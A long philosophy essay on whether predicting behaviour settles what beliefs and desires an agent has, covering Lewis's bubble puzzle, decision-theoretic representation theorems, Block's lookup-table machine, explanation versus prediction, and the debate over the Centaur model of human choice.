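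3. When Karl learns e, he drops the cells where e is false and divides the credence of every remaining world by P(e). The worlds within a remaining cell keep the same credences relative to one another, and their utilities don't change, so the cell's average utility doesn't change either. Its total credence is its old total divided by P(e), which is the same on both interpretations.
4. The interpretations therefore still agree about every cell. By step 2, they still give every act the same value, and the same reasoning applies to whatever Karl learns next. If one of them fits, so does the other.

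Swapping pairs of worlds is only one way to exploit this. We could give the normal and void worlds in the hitting cell each a credence of 0.5 and a utility of 98. We could put all the credence on the void world and give it a utility of 98. We could even say that Karl's credences and utilities are undefined for anything smaller than a cell, so that he has no opinion about what lies outside his bubble. For any credence we give the void world, there are utilities that bring the average to 98, so there are infinitely many interpretations.

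Asking Karl what he thinks wouldn't help. If he says there are stars beyond the solar system, he makes the same sounds in the normal world and in the void world that matches it. Both interpretations predict his answer, though on one of them he doesn't believe what he seems to be saying.

A better instrument, such as a telescope, may enlarge Karl's bubble and so rule out some of the interpretations on which he believes in a void, much as each improvement to Dennett's thermostat ruled out some interpretations of it. But other interpretations of this kind will remain as long as the bubble has an outside.

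The size of the bubble depends on what we count as immediate evidence and action. It is vast if Karl's evidence includes the stars themselves, but shrinks to Karl himself if his evidence includes only his sensations and his actions are only acts of will. Someone might object that there is no limit to what a person could choose, since perhaps God could let Karl decide whether a fly near Alpha Centauri lives or dies. Williams answers that Karl's direct action would be telling God his choice, which would happen inside the bubble.

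The proof also assumes that Karl becomes certain of his evidence, which may be unrealistic. In a bad light, he might become only 90% confident that there is a dagger in front of him. The usual rule is then to average the credences he would have if he were certain there was a dagger and those he would have if he were certain there wasn't, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The interpretations agree about each cell in both cases, so they agree about the average. This reasoning would not apply if experience could directly change Karl's credence that the world is void, for example by setting it at 0.0001 when friends reassure him. Whether the world is void would then be part of his evidence, and the normal and void worlds would fall into different cells. Williams thinks that anyone who wants to block the argument this way needs a theory of why experience has such effects, and nobody has a well-developed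 one.

Someone who holds the predictive criterion has to accept that the swapped interpretation of Karl is as correct as the sensible one. A follower of Dennett might prefer whichever interpretation takes less information to state. That isn't obviously the sensible one, since a void world has a strange boundary but much less in it. This preference would also add economy as a criterion beyond predictive success.

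If predicting behaviour were the only constraint on interpretation, there would be no fact about whether you have ever thought about a distant star, as opposed to thinking that things near you are as they would be if there were one. Williams thinks this would be astonishing. An idealist in the tradition of George Berkeley could avoid it by denying that there is any world beyond experience for interpretations to disagree about. Lewis and Williams instead look for further constraints, which favour interpretations that give the agent reasonable attitudes.

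### Evidential and causal decision theory

The formula for V above comes from evidential decision theory, in which the value of an act depends on how good the world is likely to be given that the agent performs it. Many philosophers reject this theory because of Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is almost always right has put £1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. You can take the closed box alone or both it and an open box containing £1,000. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains £1 million, so evidential decision theory recommends doing that. But the money is already there or not, so either way you get £1,000 more by taking both.

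Causal decision theorists such as Lewis think you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On their theory, we first list hypotheses about things the agent's choice can't affect, called causal backgrounds. We then work out an act's average utility within each background and weight it by the agent's credence in that background, ignoring any evidence the act gives about which background is actual.

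Lewis thought we could swap any pair of worlds that share a cell, but this is a problem for his argument because "the world is normal" and "the world is void" are different backgrounds. Suppose we change the example so that leaving the seesaw alone has a utility of 60 in both the normal and the void world, and Karl's credence that he will hit it is 0.5. On the sensible interpretation, hitting has a value of 98 and not hitting has a value of 60. If we swap the two worlds in which he hits it and leave the others as they are, his credence that the world is void rises from 0.02 to 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.5. Hitting is still worth 98 according to the evidential theory, but according to the causal theory it is now worth only 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, so he should leave the seesaw alone.

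Williams concludes that Lewis's argument fails on Lewis's own theory of choice. In his example, a decision about whether to announce a progressive tax, a similar swap lowers the value of announcing it from 7.8 to −45. Announcing the tax is still the better option, but the seesaw case shows that a swap can also change the choice. The difference between the theories matters for the argument as Lewis sketched it, and much less for the conclusion, though Elliott says it shouldn't much matter for his discussion of Lewis.

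Williams finds a different swap that works on the causal theory, which exchanges the two backgrounds completely instead of swapping one pair of worlds. In every cell, the credence and average utility of the void part are exchanged with those of the normal part. The causal value of an act is a sum with one term for each background, so the exchange only reorders the terms. The swap in the table was of this kind, so hitting still has a value of 98 and not hitting 9.8. The method requires both backgrounds to be compatible with every combination of evidence and action. Void worlds meet this condition because they match normal worlds in everything Karl observes or does. An interpreter who accepts the causal theory therefore has less freedom to rearrange credences within a cell, but still can't tell from behaviour which background Karl believes in.

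### Could a different theorem settle it?

The bubble puzzle arises because we can choose between only a few of the ways the world might be, while the theorems need preferences over many more. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can get from a person's preferences to a single interpretation. They say each one either leaves the person's beliefs unsettled, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or requires information that an interpreter who knew only the physical facts wouldn't have.

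The theorem that most impressed Lewis and Davidson implies that a person's preferences may not settle what she believes. Ethan Bolker proved it for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people have preferences about which claims are true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla and two claims: that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen in December and she will have a successful career. There may be a fact about which claim Karla thinks is likelier, but her preferences may not reveal it.

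For example, suppose Karla would much rather have the snow in London. On one interpretation, the London claim has credence 0.2 and utility 10, and the Copenhagen claim has credence 0.24 and utility 2.5. (In Jeffrey's theory, a claim that is bound to be true has utility 0.) We can get a second interpretation by multiplying each claim's credence by 1 + 0.1 × its utility, and dividing its utility by the same number. The London claim then has credence 0.4 and utility 5, and the Copenhagen claim has credence 0.3 and utility 2. The new credences still obey the rules of probability, provided that nothing has a utility of −10 or less. The new utilities rank all claims in the same order as the old ones, so Karla's preferences haven't changed. But the Copenhagen claim is more likely than the London claim on the first interpretation and less likely on the second.

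Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that such a reversal is possible for any two logically independent claims, unless their credences or utilities are close to zero. This seems too strong. If Karla didn't care where it snowed, we would multiply both credences by the same number, and their order would stay the same. The problem is still serious for Davidson, whose interpreter starts from the sentences that Karla holds true. Let's assume she holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above 0.5. If one interpretation gives two sentences credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and another swaps those credences, the interpretations disagree about which sentence she holds true. An interpreter who followed a principle of charity, and tried to make the sentences she holds true come out true, couldn't tell which of the two to choose.

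Leonard Savage's theorem yields a unique set of credences, but only under assumptions that ordinary people don't satisfy. For every outcome, Savage requires an act that would bring it about whatever the world was like. One of Karla's options, for example, would have to give humanity another 200,000 years even if a meteorite was about to kill everyone. A later version of the theorem needs only two acts with constant outcomes, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two is too many. It seems possible to have beliefs and desires without having preferences about acts one knows to be impossible.

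People also violate the more modest constraints. Meacham and Weisberg note that many of us would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. In experiments, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found regular violations of expected utility theory. We can always explain such choices by adding a special utility for getting a bargain. But if we do this whenever the theory fails, a person's utilities become whatever is left of her preferences after we take out her beliefs, and the claim that people maximise expected utility becomes trivial.

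The remaining theorems need information that the interpreter doesn't have. James Joyce gets a unique set of credences from Jeffrey's theory by adding facts about which of two claims Karla is more confident in. Those facts would settle the question about the snow, but an interpreter trying to find out what she believes can't start with them. Richard Bradley instead adds preferences between conditional claims. Karla might rather learn that if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine, than that if there is beef, there will be beer. We could offer her a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but we couldn't infer from her choice of meal which conditional she would rather have true.

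Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't claim to have ruled out every possible theorem, but they think the prospects are bleak because the constraints would have to be weak enough for ordinary people to satisfy and strong enough to leave only one interpretation. Causal decision theory wouldn't help, since it is usually built on a theory such as Jeffrey's and adds beliefs about causes, which are especially hard to infer from behaviour. This is a strong argument against anyone who hopes to derive beliefs and desires from choices alone. Elliott denies that Lewis was one of them, since Lewis didn't expect fit alone to settle what anyone believes.

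## Can behaviour be predicted from beliefs that are not there?

The swapped interpretation still gives Karl beliefs, though strange ones. Some philosophers have described systems that seem to have no beliefs, even though anyone who treated them as believers could predict everything they did. If such a system is possible, being predictable in this way is not enough for having beliefs.

### A machine that looks everything up

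Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that could pass the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In an hour-long test, people can type only finitely many different sequences of sentences. A large team of programmers picks out all the sequences that read as conversations in which the second party replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth line of one of them, and so on.

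In another version, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark the judge might make after that, so the conversations form a branching tree. Suppose the judge mentions that it is raining and asks Aunt Bertha what she will take to the shops. We can predict the answer by assuming that she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, though the machine only looks up the next reply on that branch.

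To estimate the size of the list, Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible sequences. The tree is smaller because it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but if the judge speaks 50 times, it still needs about 10^750 replies. Even three remarks from the judge require about 10^45 replies, and six require about 10^90, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

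Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason, not cleverness, and he says in a note that the machine has no mental states at all. So two systems could behave alike in every possible situation, yet differ in whether they think because they process information differently. Block calls this doctrine psychologism. It doesn't require thinkers to work as we do, and Block excludes only processing that is too simple. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

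The machine could control a robot as well as type. The robot's senses might register only finitely many inputs, as an eye would if it sent the brain pictures made of black and white dots. Programmers could then, in principle, list every sequence of inputs and store a movement for each. Such a robot could cross the road to a café, or stay put when the lights were off.

### The Martian marionette

Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983). As Byrne reports it, a human body has lost its brain, and a computer on Mars controls its movements. The computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given each possible history and present stimulation. "The Body", as Peacocke calls it, therefore behaves as a human being would. We could predict that it will walk to a café by attributing to it a belief that the café sells coffee and a desire for some.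 But its legs move because the list has an entry for that situation. Peacocke thinks that The Body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

Byrne finds this verdict debatable. He also thinks the Martians and the distance in the story are misleading, because we should reach the same verdict if someone shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in The Body's head. The only remaining objection to The Body is then the list, which makes it very like Block's robot.

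### Does it matter that nobody could build one?

One might dismiss these machines because they are physically impossible. Lancaster University's *Dennett Defends the Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes a passage from *True Believers* in which Dennett notes that the brain is finite and compact but can learn new behaviour almost without limit. He infers that it must have some economical way of generating representations. By the same reasoning, anything in our world that could talk sensibly for an hour would need some economical organisation too, so its conversation would be excellent evidence that it wasn't using a table. This may help explain the conflict Shieber (2007) tries to resolve in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Philosophers generally think that passing the Turing Test isn't sufficient for intelligence, but it is hard not to think that a machine that passed would be intelligent.

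Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that it may even be physically possible, since matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, and then the whole list would fit inside a head. The programmers could also shorten the list by restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or by having the machine imitate an ordinary person who gets bored and complains about the test. But even if they had to prepare for only a million remarks at each turn, 50 turns would still take 10^300 replies.

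A follower of Dennett might therefore say that predictability is enough for belief only under our laws of nature. Block has a good answer. If everything in our world that can converse sensibly is also intelligent, there is presumably a reason, perhaps that both require a certain kind of cognitive structure. We should then identify intelligence with that structure rather than with the ability to converse. The fact that the table is physically impossible makes prediction better evidence of belief, but it doesn't show that belief consists in being predictable.

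### Perhaps the machine has beliefs

Someone who takes Dennett's formula literally should say that Block is wrong and the machine does have beliefs. There is some reason to agree. If the judge says her name is Ann, the machine moves to a branch where later replies use the name Ann. Its state then results from what she told it and affects what it does next, much as a belief would. The replies also contain a real pattern by Dennett's definition, since a description of Aunt Bertha is far shorter than the whole tree.

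Suppose Ann says it is raining in one conversation and sunny in another. These remarks lead to different branches, and no single stored item makes the machine call her Ann on both. The programmers wrote her name separately into every reply that uses it. If someone deleted the name from one reply, the others would stay the same, whereas a woman who forgot Ann's name would stop using it in many different conversations. This is probably the best reason to agree with Block, who says only that the machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness" and admits he can't say much about what that is. Anyone who thinks only behaviour matters will deny that the difference is relevant, and it isn't clear how to persuade them without relying on the intuition they reject.

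When Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, he instead suggested that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed. This definition excludes Block's machine, but, as Block points out, it does so by putting a condition on what happens inside the machine.

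### Perhaps the beliefs are someone else's

Block says all the intelligence his machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun and put it on the list. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But if people gave a machine ways of learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to its parents.

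However, the programmers don't have the beliefs that predict the machine's replies. They may have died long before the test, in which case none of them believes that the judge's name is Ann. They also don't have to share Aunt Bertha's opinions. If she thinks the moon landings were faked, the programmers only need to believe that she would say so. Block also notes that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, and then there would be no programmers.

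This reply works better when someone is listening. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because a person at the other end hears the questions. If Martians watched through The Body's eyes and chose each of its movements, we could say that the beliefs about the café were theirs. But Byrne points out that if the verdict on The Body depended on whether its operators could think, an interpreter would first have to know whether the Martians were thinkers or the marionettes of Venusians, who might in turn be the marionettes of Plutonians, and so on. So it is better to judge The Body by how its movements come about, regardless of who set things up that way.

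### Adding a condition

The philosopher William Child distinguishes between pure and supplemented interpretationism. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing*, the pure view is that being interpretable as having certain beliefs is sufficient for having them. On the supplemented view, it is sufficient only if some background conditions also hold. Their example is Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance do better than treating the thing as a physical system or an artefact. This rules out simple devices such as the thermostat, but not Block's machine, since predicting what Aunt Bertha would say is much easier than searching 10^750 replies.

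So a supplemented interpretationist needs a condition on what causes the behaviour. Dennett's ban on exponential explosion is one candidate, but Block thinks it fails however we read it. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the table might pass. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might fail, because our own methods may only postpone it. Block adds that ruling out one counterexample this way doesn't rule out others. A computer might calculate the path of every particle in your body and make a robot move as you would. It would solve the same equations repeatedly, so it need not cause an explosion, but Block thinks it would be simulating your thinking without thinking. He admits that his argument here is incomplete. This case is much less clear than the table, because the simulation would keep track of whatever inside you produces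 your behaviour.

The example of Ann's name suggests a more promising condition. If a system has a belief, the various things that the belief would lead us to predict should have a common cause. This doesn't commit us to Fodor's sentences in the head, and it leaves open how a reason causes an action. Child (1994) argues in *Causality, interpretation, and the mind* that we can understand the mental in causal terms without treating attitudes as internal entities that interact with one another.

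Anyone who adds such a condition has given up pure interpretationism, but not necessarily the predictive criterion. The condition could determine whether a system has any beliefs, and prediction could then determine which ones. Another of Block's examples makes this division hard to maintain. He points out that someone who understands only English could memorise responses in Chinese. Suppose a woman has done this for every question about chemistry. She clearly has beliefs, but the interpretation that best predicts her answers is that she knows chemistry, which she doesn't. A defender of prediction can reply that we should also watch what she does, since she might mix two chemicals just after warning someone in Chinese not to. But if she had memorised the right movements as well, even this test would fail. We would then have to apply the condition on causes to her beliefs about chemistry in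 particular, and prediction alone would no longer settle what she believes.

Lewis offers a different sort of condition when he remarks that we should judge Karl as a member of a kind. An interpretation of a whole kind has to cover its members at different times and in different circumstances, so Lewis thought it should be a scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states, preferably by identifying each attitude with a state. If The Body counts as human, and the best scheme for humans identifies beliefs with brain states, then The Body has no beliefs, because it has no brain. If its kind is bodies run by computers on Mars, we have to look for the right states in the computer. Lewis accepted that it can be unclear which kind something belongs to, and that what it believes may then be indeterminate.

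His remark helps less with Block's machine, which may be the only one of its kind. It also has the odd consequence that, if all human beings turned out to have tables in their heads, the best scheme for humans would have to assign beliefs to states of the tables. Block isn't sure what he would say in that case, but he allows that he might have to call his machine intelligent. He thinks the question is no more damaging to his view than asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God.

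### Byrne's ideal interpreter

The table and The Body are meant to show that something can be predictable as a believer without having beliefs. Byrne mostly argues instead that people can have beliefs an ideal interpreter would miss. Suppose you are walking alone in a forest and glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You believe for a moment that there is a rabbit ahead, but you give no sign of it and soon forget. An interpreter who knew only your actual behaviour could not tell whether you had seen the rabbit. Yet you did have the belief, and you might have told a rabbit hunter about the rabbit if you had met one a little further on.

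We could give the interpreter a vast number of facts about what you would have done, but then she would no longer resemble any real interpreter. Dennett's ideal interpreter is an improved version of an ordinary observer, and Davidson's is an improved anthropologist. Neither an observer nor an anthropologist has such facts beyond what they can work out from watching people. Byrne has other examples that trouble only Dennett's interpreter, who has to observe the person she interprets. In one, a man with extraordinary senses correctly believes that nobody is observing him, but would lose that belief as soon as an interpreter started watching.

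Byrne also considers a weaker view, on which the interpreter may miss some beliefs but is right about any she attributes. A man looks at a cup, says it is there and reaches for it when the tea is ready. The interpreter concludes that he believes there is a cup on the table. But he may think the cup is an illusion and be pretending to be fooled. To rule this out, she would again need to know what he would have done in other circumstances.

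These arguments count against the predictive criterion only if it concerns predictions of what people actually do. Byrne objects to the claim that an interpreter could always discover the facts about someone's mind. He says that none of his objections requires those facts to go beyond facts about how people are disposed to behave. Lewis's condition of fit already covers what an agent would do, so it can take into account your readiness to tell the hunter about the rabbit. But our everyday success in interpreting each other gives less support to a criterion of this kind, because we never check most of the predictions it requires.

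Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, gives interpreters a role without making their judgements decisive. In his example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia, who concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. Curry says that whether George has this belief depends on whether he sufficiently resembles Nadia's model of someone who has it, not on whether she thinks he does. Her model includes refusing burgers when nobody is looking, so she is mistaken about George. On Curry's account, such models also cover how a person is disposed to think and feel. If Block is right about his machine, it could match a model's description of what a believer does but not of how a believer is disposed to think and feel.

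## What does explaining an action add to predicting it?

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel thought that explaining an action adds very little to predicting it. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), he and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and facts about the circumstances. Suppose a car's radiator cracks overnight. The explanation is that it was full of water and tightly shut, the temperature fell well below freezing, and water expands when it freezes. Someone who had known all this the evening before could have used the same argument to predict the crack. According to Hempel's symmetry thesis, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we give the argument before or after the event.

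The thesis implies that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Michael Scriven attacked this claim in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959). We might explain that a species survived a flood because it could swim, though nobody could have predicted the flood, and so nobody could have predicted that the species would survive it. Hempel could answer that the flood is part of the explanation, and that anyone who had known about it could have made the prediction. Another of Scriven's cases is harder to answer. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the brain disease paresis, but most of them never do. Syphilis seems to explain why a man has paresis, even though we would have predicted that he would escape it. Hempel thought that we don't yet have a full explanation in such cases. If so, we rarely have a full explanation of what people do. For example,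 a woman may buy a cake because she felt like one, even though she resisted the same wish on most other days.

The thesis also implies that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. A defender of the predictive criterion would most like this claim to be true, but Hempel himself came to doubt it. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. In another counterexample, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is 45° above the horizon. We can calculate either length from the other, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length, not the other way round.

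A belief, like the barometer, can help predict an event without explaining it. Suppose that whenever the woman near the café is tired, she wants coffee and also thinks that she is getting old. An observer who knew only about her thought that she is getting old could reliably predict that she would soon cross the road, even though that thought isn't why she crosses.

### Having a reason and acting for it

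In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson discusses a harder kind of case, like that of a woman who wants coffee and would also be glad to see her brother in the café. Suppose coffee and seeing her brother each have a utility of 7 for her, and the walk has a utility of −2. Crossing to the café is then worth 12 if she can have both, 5 if she can have only one, and −2 if she can have neither, so either desire is enough to predict that she will cross. Now suppose the smell of coffee prompts her to cross, and she remembers her brother only when she sees him through the window. She had two good reasons to cross but acted only on her desire for coffee.

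Suppose a woman wanted coffee and also wanted to see her brother, and each desire gave her a reason to cross the street. According to Davidson, saying that she crossed because she wanted coffee means that this desire caused her to cross. He argued for this partly by challenging his opponents to explain what else could make the desire for coffee, rather than the desire to see her brother, the one she acted on, and they had no good alternative account.

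Curry (2018) argues in *Beliefs as inner causes* that we can explain actions without supposing that beliefs are inner causes. He uses Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and one event produces another if it helps bring the other about. Curry accepts that actions depend on beliefs. For example, his niece would not have freely confessed a wrongdoing to her mother if she hadn't believed that her mother loved her unconditionally. But he follows Gilbert Ryle in treating this belief as a pattern in the niece's life, which includes feeling safe with her mother and telling her about everything important. On his view, we explain the confession by showing how it belongs to this pattern, and we don't need to describe the mechanism that produced it.

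Psychologists often cite Davidson to support their assumption that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes. Curry says the psychologists have no evidence for this and that Davidson's view was subtler. Davidson agreed with Ryle that beliefs are dispositions. He took the cause of an action to be an event closely associated with the belief, such as noticing or remembering something. In the woman's case, this could be the moment she smelled the coffee.

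Curry's argument is a good reason not to infer from the way people explain their actions that there are sentences in the head. It is harder to see how we could work out why the woman crossed from dependence alone. She would have crossed without her desire for coffee, because she would have remembered her brother a moment later, and she would also have crossed without her desire to see him. A follower of Ryle could look for a difference in the wider pattern, such as whether she was thinking about coffee on the way or went straight to the counter. But if she thought about both all the way across, Davidson could still say that only one of the desires moved her. A follower of Ryle would probably say that she crossed for both reasons, or that there is no fact about which one it was, and neither answer is obviously wrong.

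### Making sense of what someone did

Many causes of what people do are not reasons for doing it. Four espressos may explain why a woman's hands are shaking, but they don't show that there was any point in shaking them. William Dray argued in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that historians explain an action by recovering the considerations that made it seem the right thing to do, rather than by bringing it under a law, as Hempel thought they did. John McDowell later drew a more general contrast between understanding an event as an example of how things tend to happen and understanding an action as roughly what the agent rationally ought to have done. Jane Heal adds that we work out what the agent ought to have done by thinking about the agent's situation ourselves. To understand a chess player's move, for example, we look at the board and ask what reasons there are for making it,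 rather than consulting a theory about chess players.

Hempel replied to Dray that a woman's good reason to cross the road doesn't explain why she crossed it, since people often fail to do what they have good reason to do. He argued that we must add that she was rational at the time, meaning she was disposed to do what her reasons supported. He thought this addition made Dray's explanations ordinary ones, which rely on how a certain kind of thing generally behaves. Hempel seems right that the merits of an action can't explain by themselves why it happened. But if the woman had two good reasons to cross, we can't tell from his addition which one she acted on, because she was rational either way.

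Any interpretation that meets Lewis's condition of fit makes sense of an agent in a weak way. Everything she does maximises expected utility, so it is the right thing to do given the beliefs and desires the interpretation assigns her, however strange they are. This can't be what explanation adds to prediction. Making sense of her is a further test only if the beliefs and desires themselves must be ones that someone in her position could intelligibly have.

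An agent's reason seems to explain an action only if it both caused the action and justified it from the agent's point of view. Without the cause, we can't say whether the woman crossed for the coffee or for her brother. Her desire for coffee must also justify crossing, or it would explain her crossing only as the espressos explain her shaking hands. Even a reason that does both may not explain the action. In a later paper, Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would free him. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement and would have justified it (at least in the weak sense), but he didn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. An observer who knew about the belief and desire might have predicted that the rope would slip,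 and been right by luck. Davidson thought that attitudes have to cause an action in the right way to explain it, and doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is.

### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) suggests that a causal explanation should show how things would have gone if the supposed cause had been different. To test whether it does, we need what Woodward calls an intervention, a change to the supposed cause that overrides whatever normally controls it. The intervention must not affect the outcome by any other route or be correlated with other causes of the outcome.

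We can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect changes. Holding the barometer's needle still doesn't stop the storm. Cutting 2 metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow to 8 metres, but the pole doesn't grow when the sun sinks and the shadow lengthens. The test works on beliefs too. If we cheered the woman up about her age but she was still as tired, she would still cross the road. If we persuaded her that the coffee machine was broken, and she had no other reason to go, she would stay where she was. Researchers use similar tests on the reasons that AI systems give for what they do. With people, it can be difficult to change just one belief. If the woman heard that the coffee machine was broken, she might also conclude that the café had closed or that her brother had gone somewhere else.

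The simplest version of the test fails when she has two reasons, because she would still cross if we took away either one. Woodward deals with such cases by holding other parts of the process as they actually were. The thought of her brother played no part in her setting off. If we hold that fixed and take away her desire for coffee, she doesn't cross. If we leave her desire for coffee operating as it did and take away her desire to see her brother, she still crosses. The test now gives the right answer, but only because we knew how she came to set off, and not just her beliefs, desires and movements.

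The test can sometimes separate two interpretations that have predicted equally well so far. Crossing is worth 7 both to the woman who is fairly confident that the café is open and to the one who doubts it but is desperate for coffee. Suppose each can instead stay at home with tea worth 20, so neither crosses. Then a friend rings from inside the café to say that it is open. Crossing is now worth 10 to the confident woman, who stays at home, and 40 to the desperate one, who sets off.

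But an interpreter can make the same adjustment as with the bet on the café, and say that the desperate woman values everything four times as much when the café is open. The tea is then worth 80 to her, so she stays at home as well. If the interpreter makes this kind of adjustment everywhere, the two interpretations will give the same predictions whatever the news.

Changing one of the woman's beliefs directly, without giving her any evidence, can't help us choose between interpretations that agree about all possible behaviour unless we have an independent way to identify the belief we are changing. The interpretations may disagree about which belief a physical change alters. In the bubble puzzle, for example, a change to Karl's brain that made him lose interest in the seesaw might count as convincing him that the world is void on one interpretation, and that it is normal on the other.

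Schueler argues in *Interpretative Explanations* that an interpretation can be wrong even if it gets every causal fact right. His example comes from a comic routine in which Andy Griffith, pretending not to recognise American football, described two groups of students who held short meetings, lined up, shouted their opinions and fought until people in striped shirts separated them. Schueler supposes that someone who sincerely thought the game was a ritual debate could be right about every movement, every sound and what caused what. He infers that whatever makes the football interpretation correct is not a causal fact.

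Schueler also thinks that the debate interpretation need not make any false predictions. He contrasts this case with two theories about an object on a radar screen, that it is a rocket and that it is a bird. Each theory predicts where the object will be next, so further readings will count against one of them. The interpretations of the game leave open so much about how people will move that both can be consistent with whatever happens.

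He is probably right that a determined observer could maintain the debate interpretation after any play. It is harder to maintain when we ask what the players would do if they had different beliefs. Suppose they came to believe they had ten seconds left and needed three points. If they are playing football, we can see why they would try to kick a goal. If they are debating, we need a new explanation of why this belief would change how they argue, and another for the next belief we consider. Someone might eventually work out a debate interpretation that gave the right answer every time. But it isn't clear how that interpretation would differ from the football one, apart from using a different word for points.

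### Centaur

Psychologists have recently disagreed about whether a very successful predictor explains anything. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers collected data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and transcribed each person's session into ordinary English. In a typical experiment, the participant repeatedly chose between slot machines with unknown payouts, and the transcript gave the instructions followed by every choice and reward. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, which means they trained it further on these transcripts to predict what the participants did.

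Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. The more probability a model gave to the choices participants actually made, the lower, and better, its score. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Roughly, this means Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, and the psychologists' models gave it 57%. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

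Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. The training data included a game about spaceships searching for treasure. On a version with magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51 and the psychologists' model 0.61. On a game with three slot machines, when the most similar experiments in its training had two, the scores were 0.42 and 0.98. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, scoring 1.65 to Llama's 1.92, though its training data included no studies of logical reasoning. When it played one slot-machine game by itself, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people.

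Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but many critics replied that it was not a theory. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) wrote that "Successful prediction does not imply successful explanation", and that cognitive scientists mainly want to explain. In the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers compared Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently inside.

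Bowers also said that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people can commonly remember about seven, and that it would respond in a millisecond if prompted to. These results seem more damaging than the comparison with clocks. If people's memory for digits is limited, they should do much worse as the list gets longer, but Centaur did not predict this. Other language models have a similar weakness. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that slightly rewording 30 moral scenarios made models' ratings less like people's, though the size of the effect varied by model.

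In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur could probably learn to predict almost any behaviour that has some regularity. No serious theory of memory allows for people recalling events more easily as time passes, but Centaur could have learned this pattern too if it had been in the data. And if Centaur had predicted badly, it would have been unclear which idea about the mind was wrong. These critics want an explanation to describe a mechanism. Dray would have wanted something else, since a full description of the mechanism behind a choice might not show why it seemed a good choice to make.

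Researchers also dispute whether Centaur's predictions depend on the tasks at all. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suggested that they might not, and that Centaur could be relying on patterns in each participant's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had performed best. It still did better than the psychologists' models on all four when the instructions were removed, and on two when only the choices were left. It did best with the full text, so it was making some use of the text besides the choices.

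Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did, which Liu and Ding take as evidence that it doesn't understand instructions. But Centaur's task is to predict participants' choices, and the rest of the transcript showed what they had been choosing. A person given the same task might well have ignored the command too.

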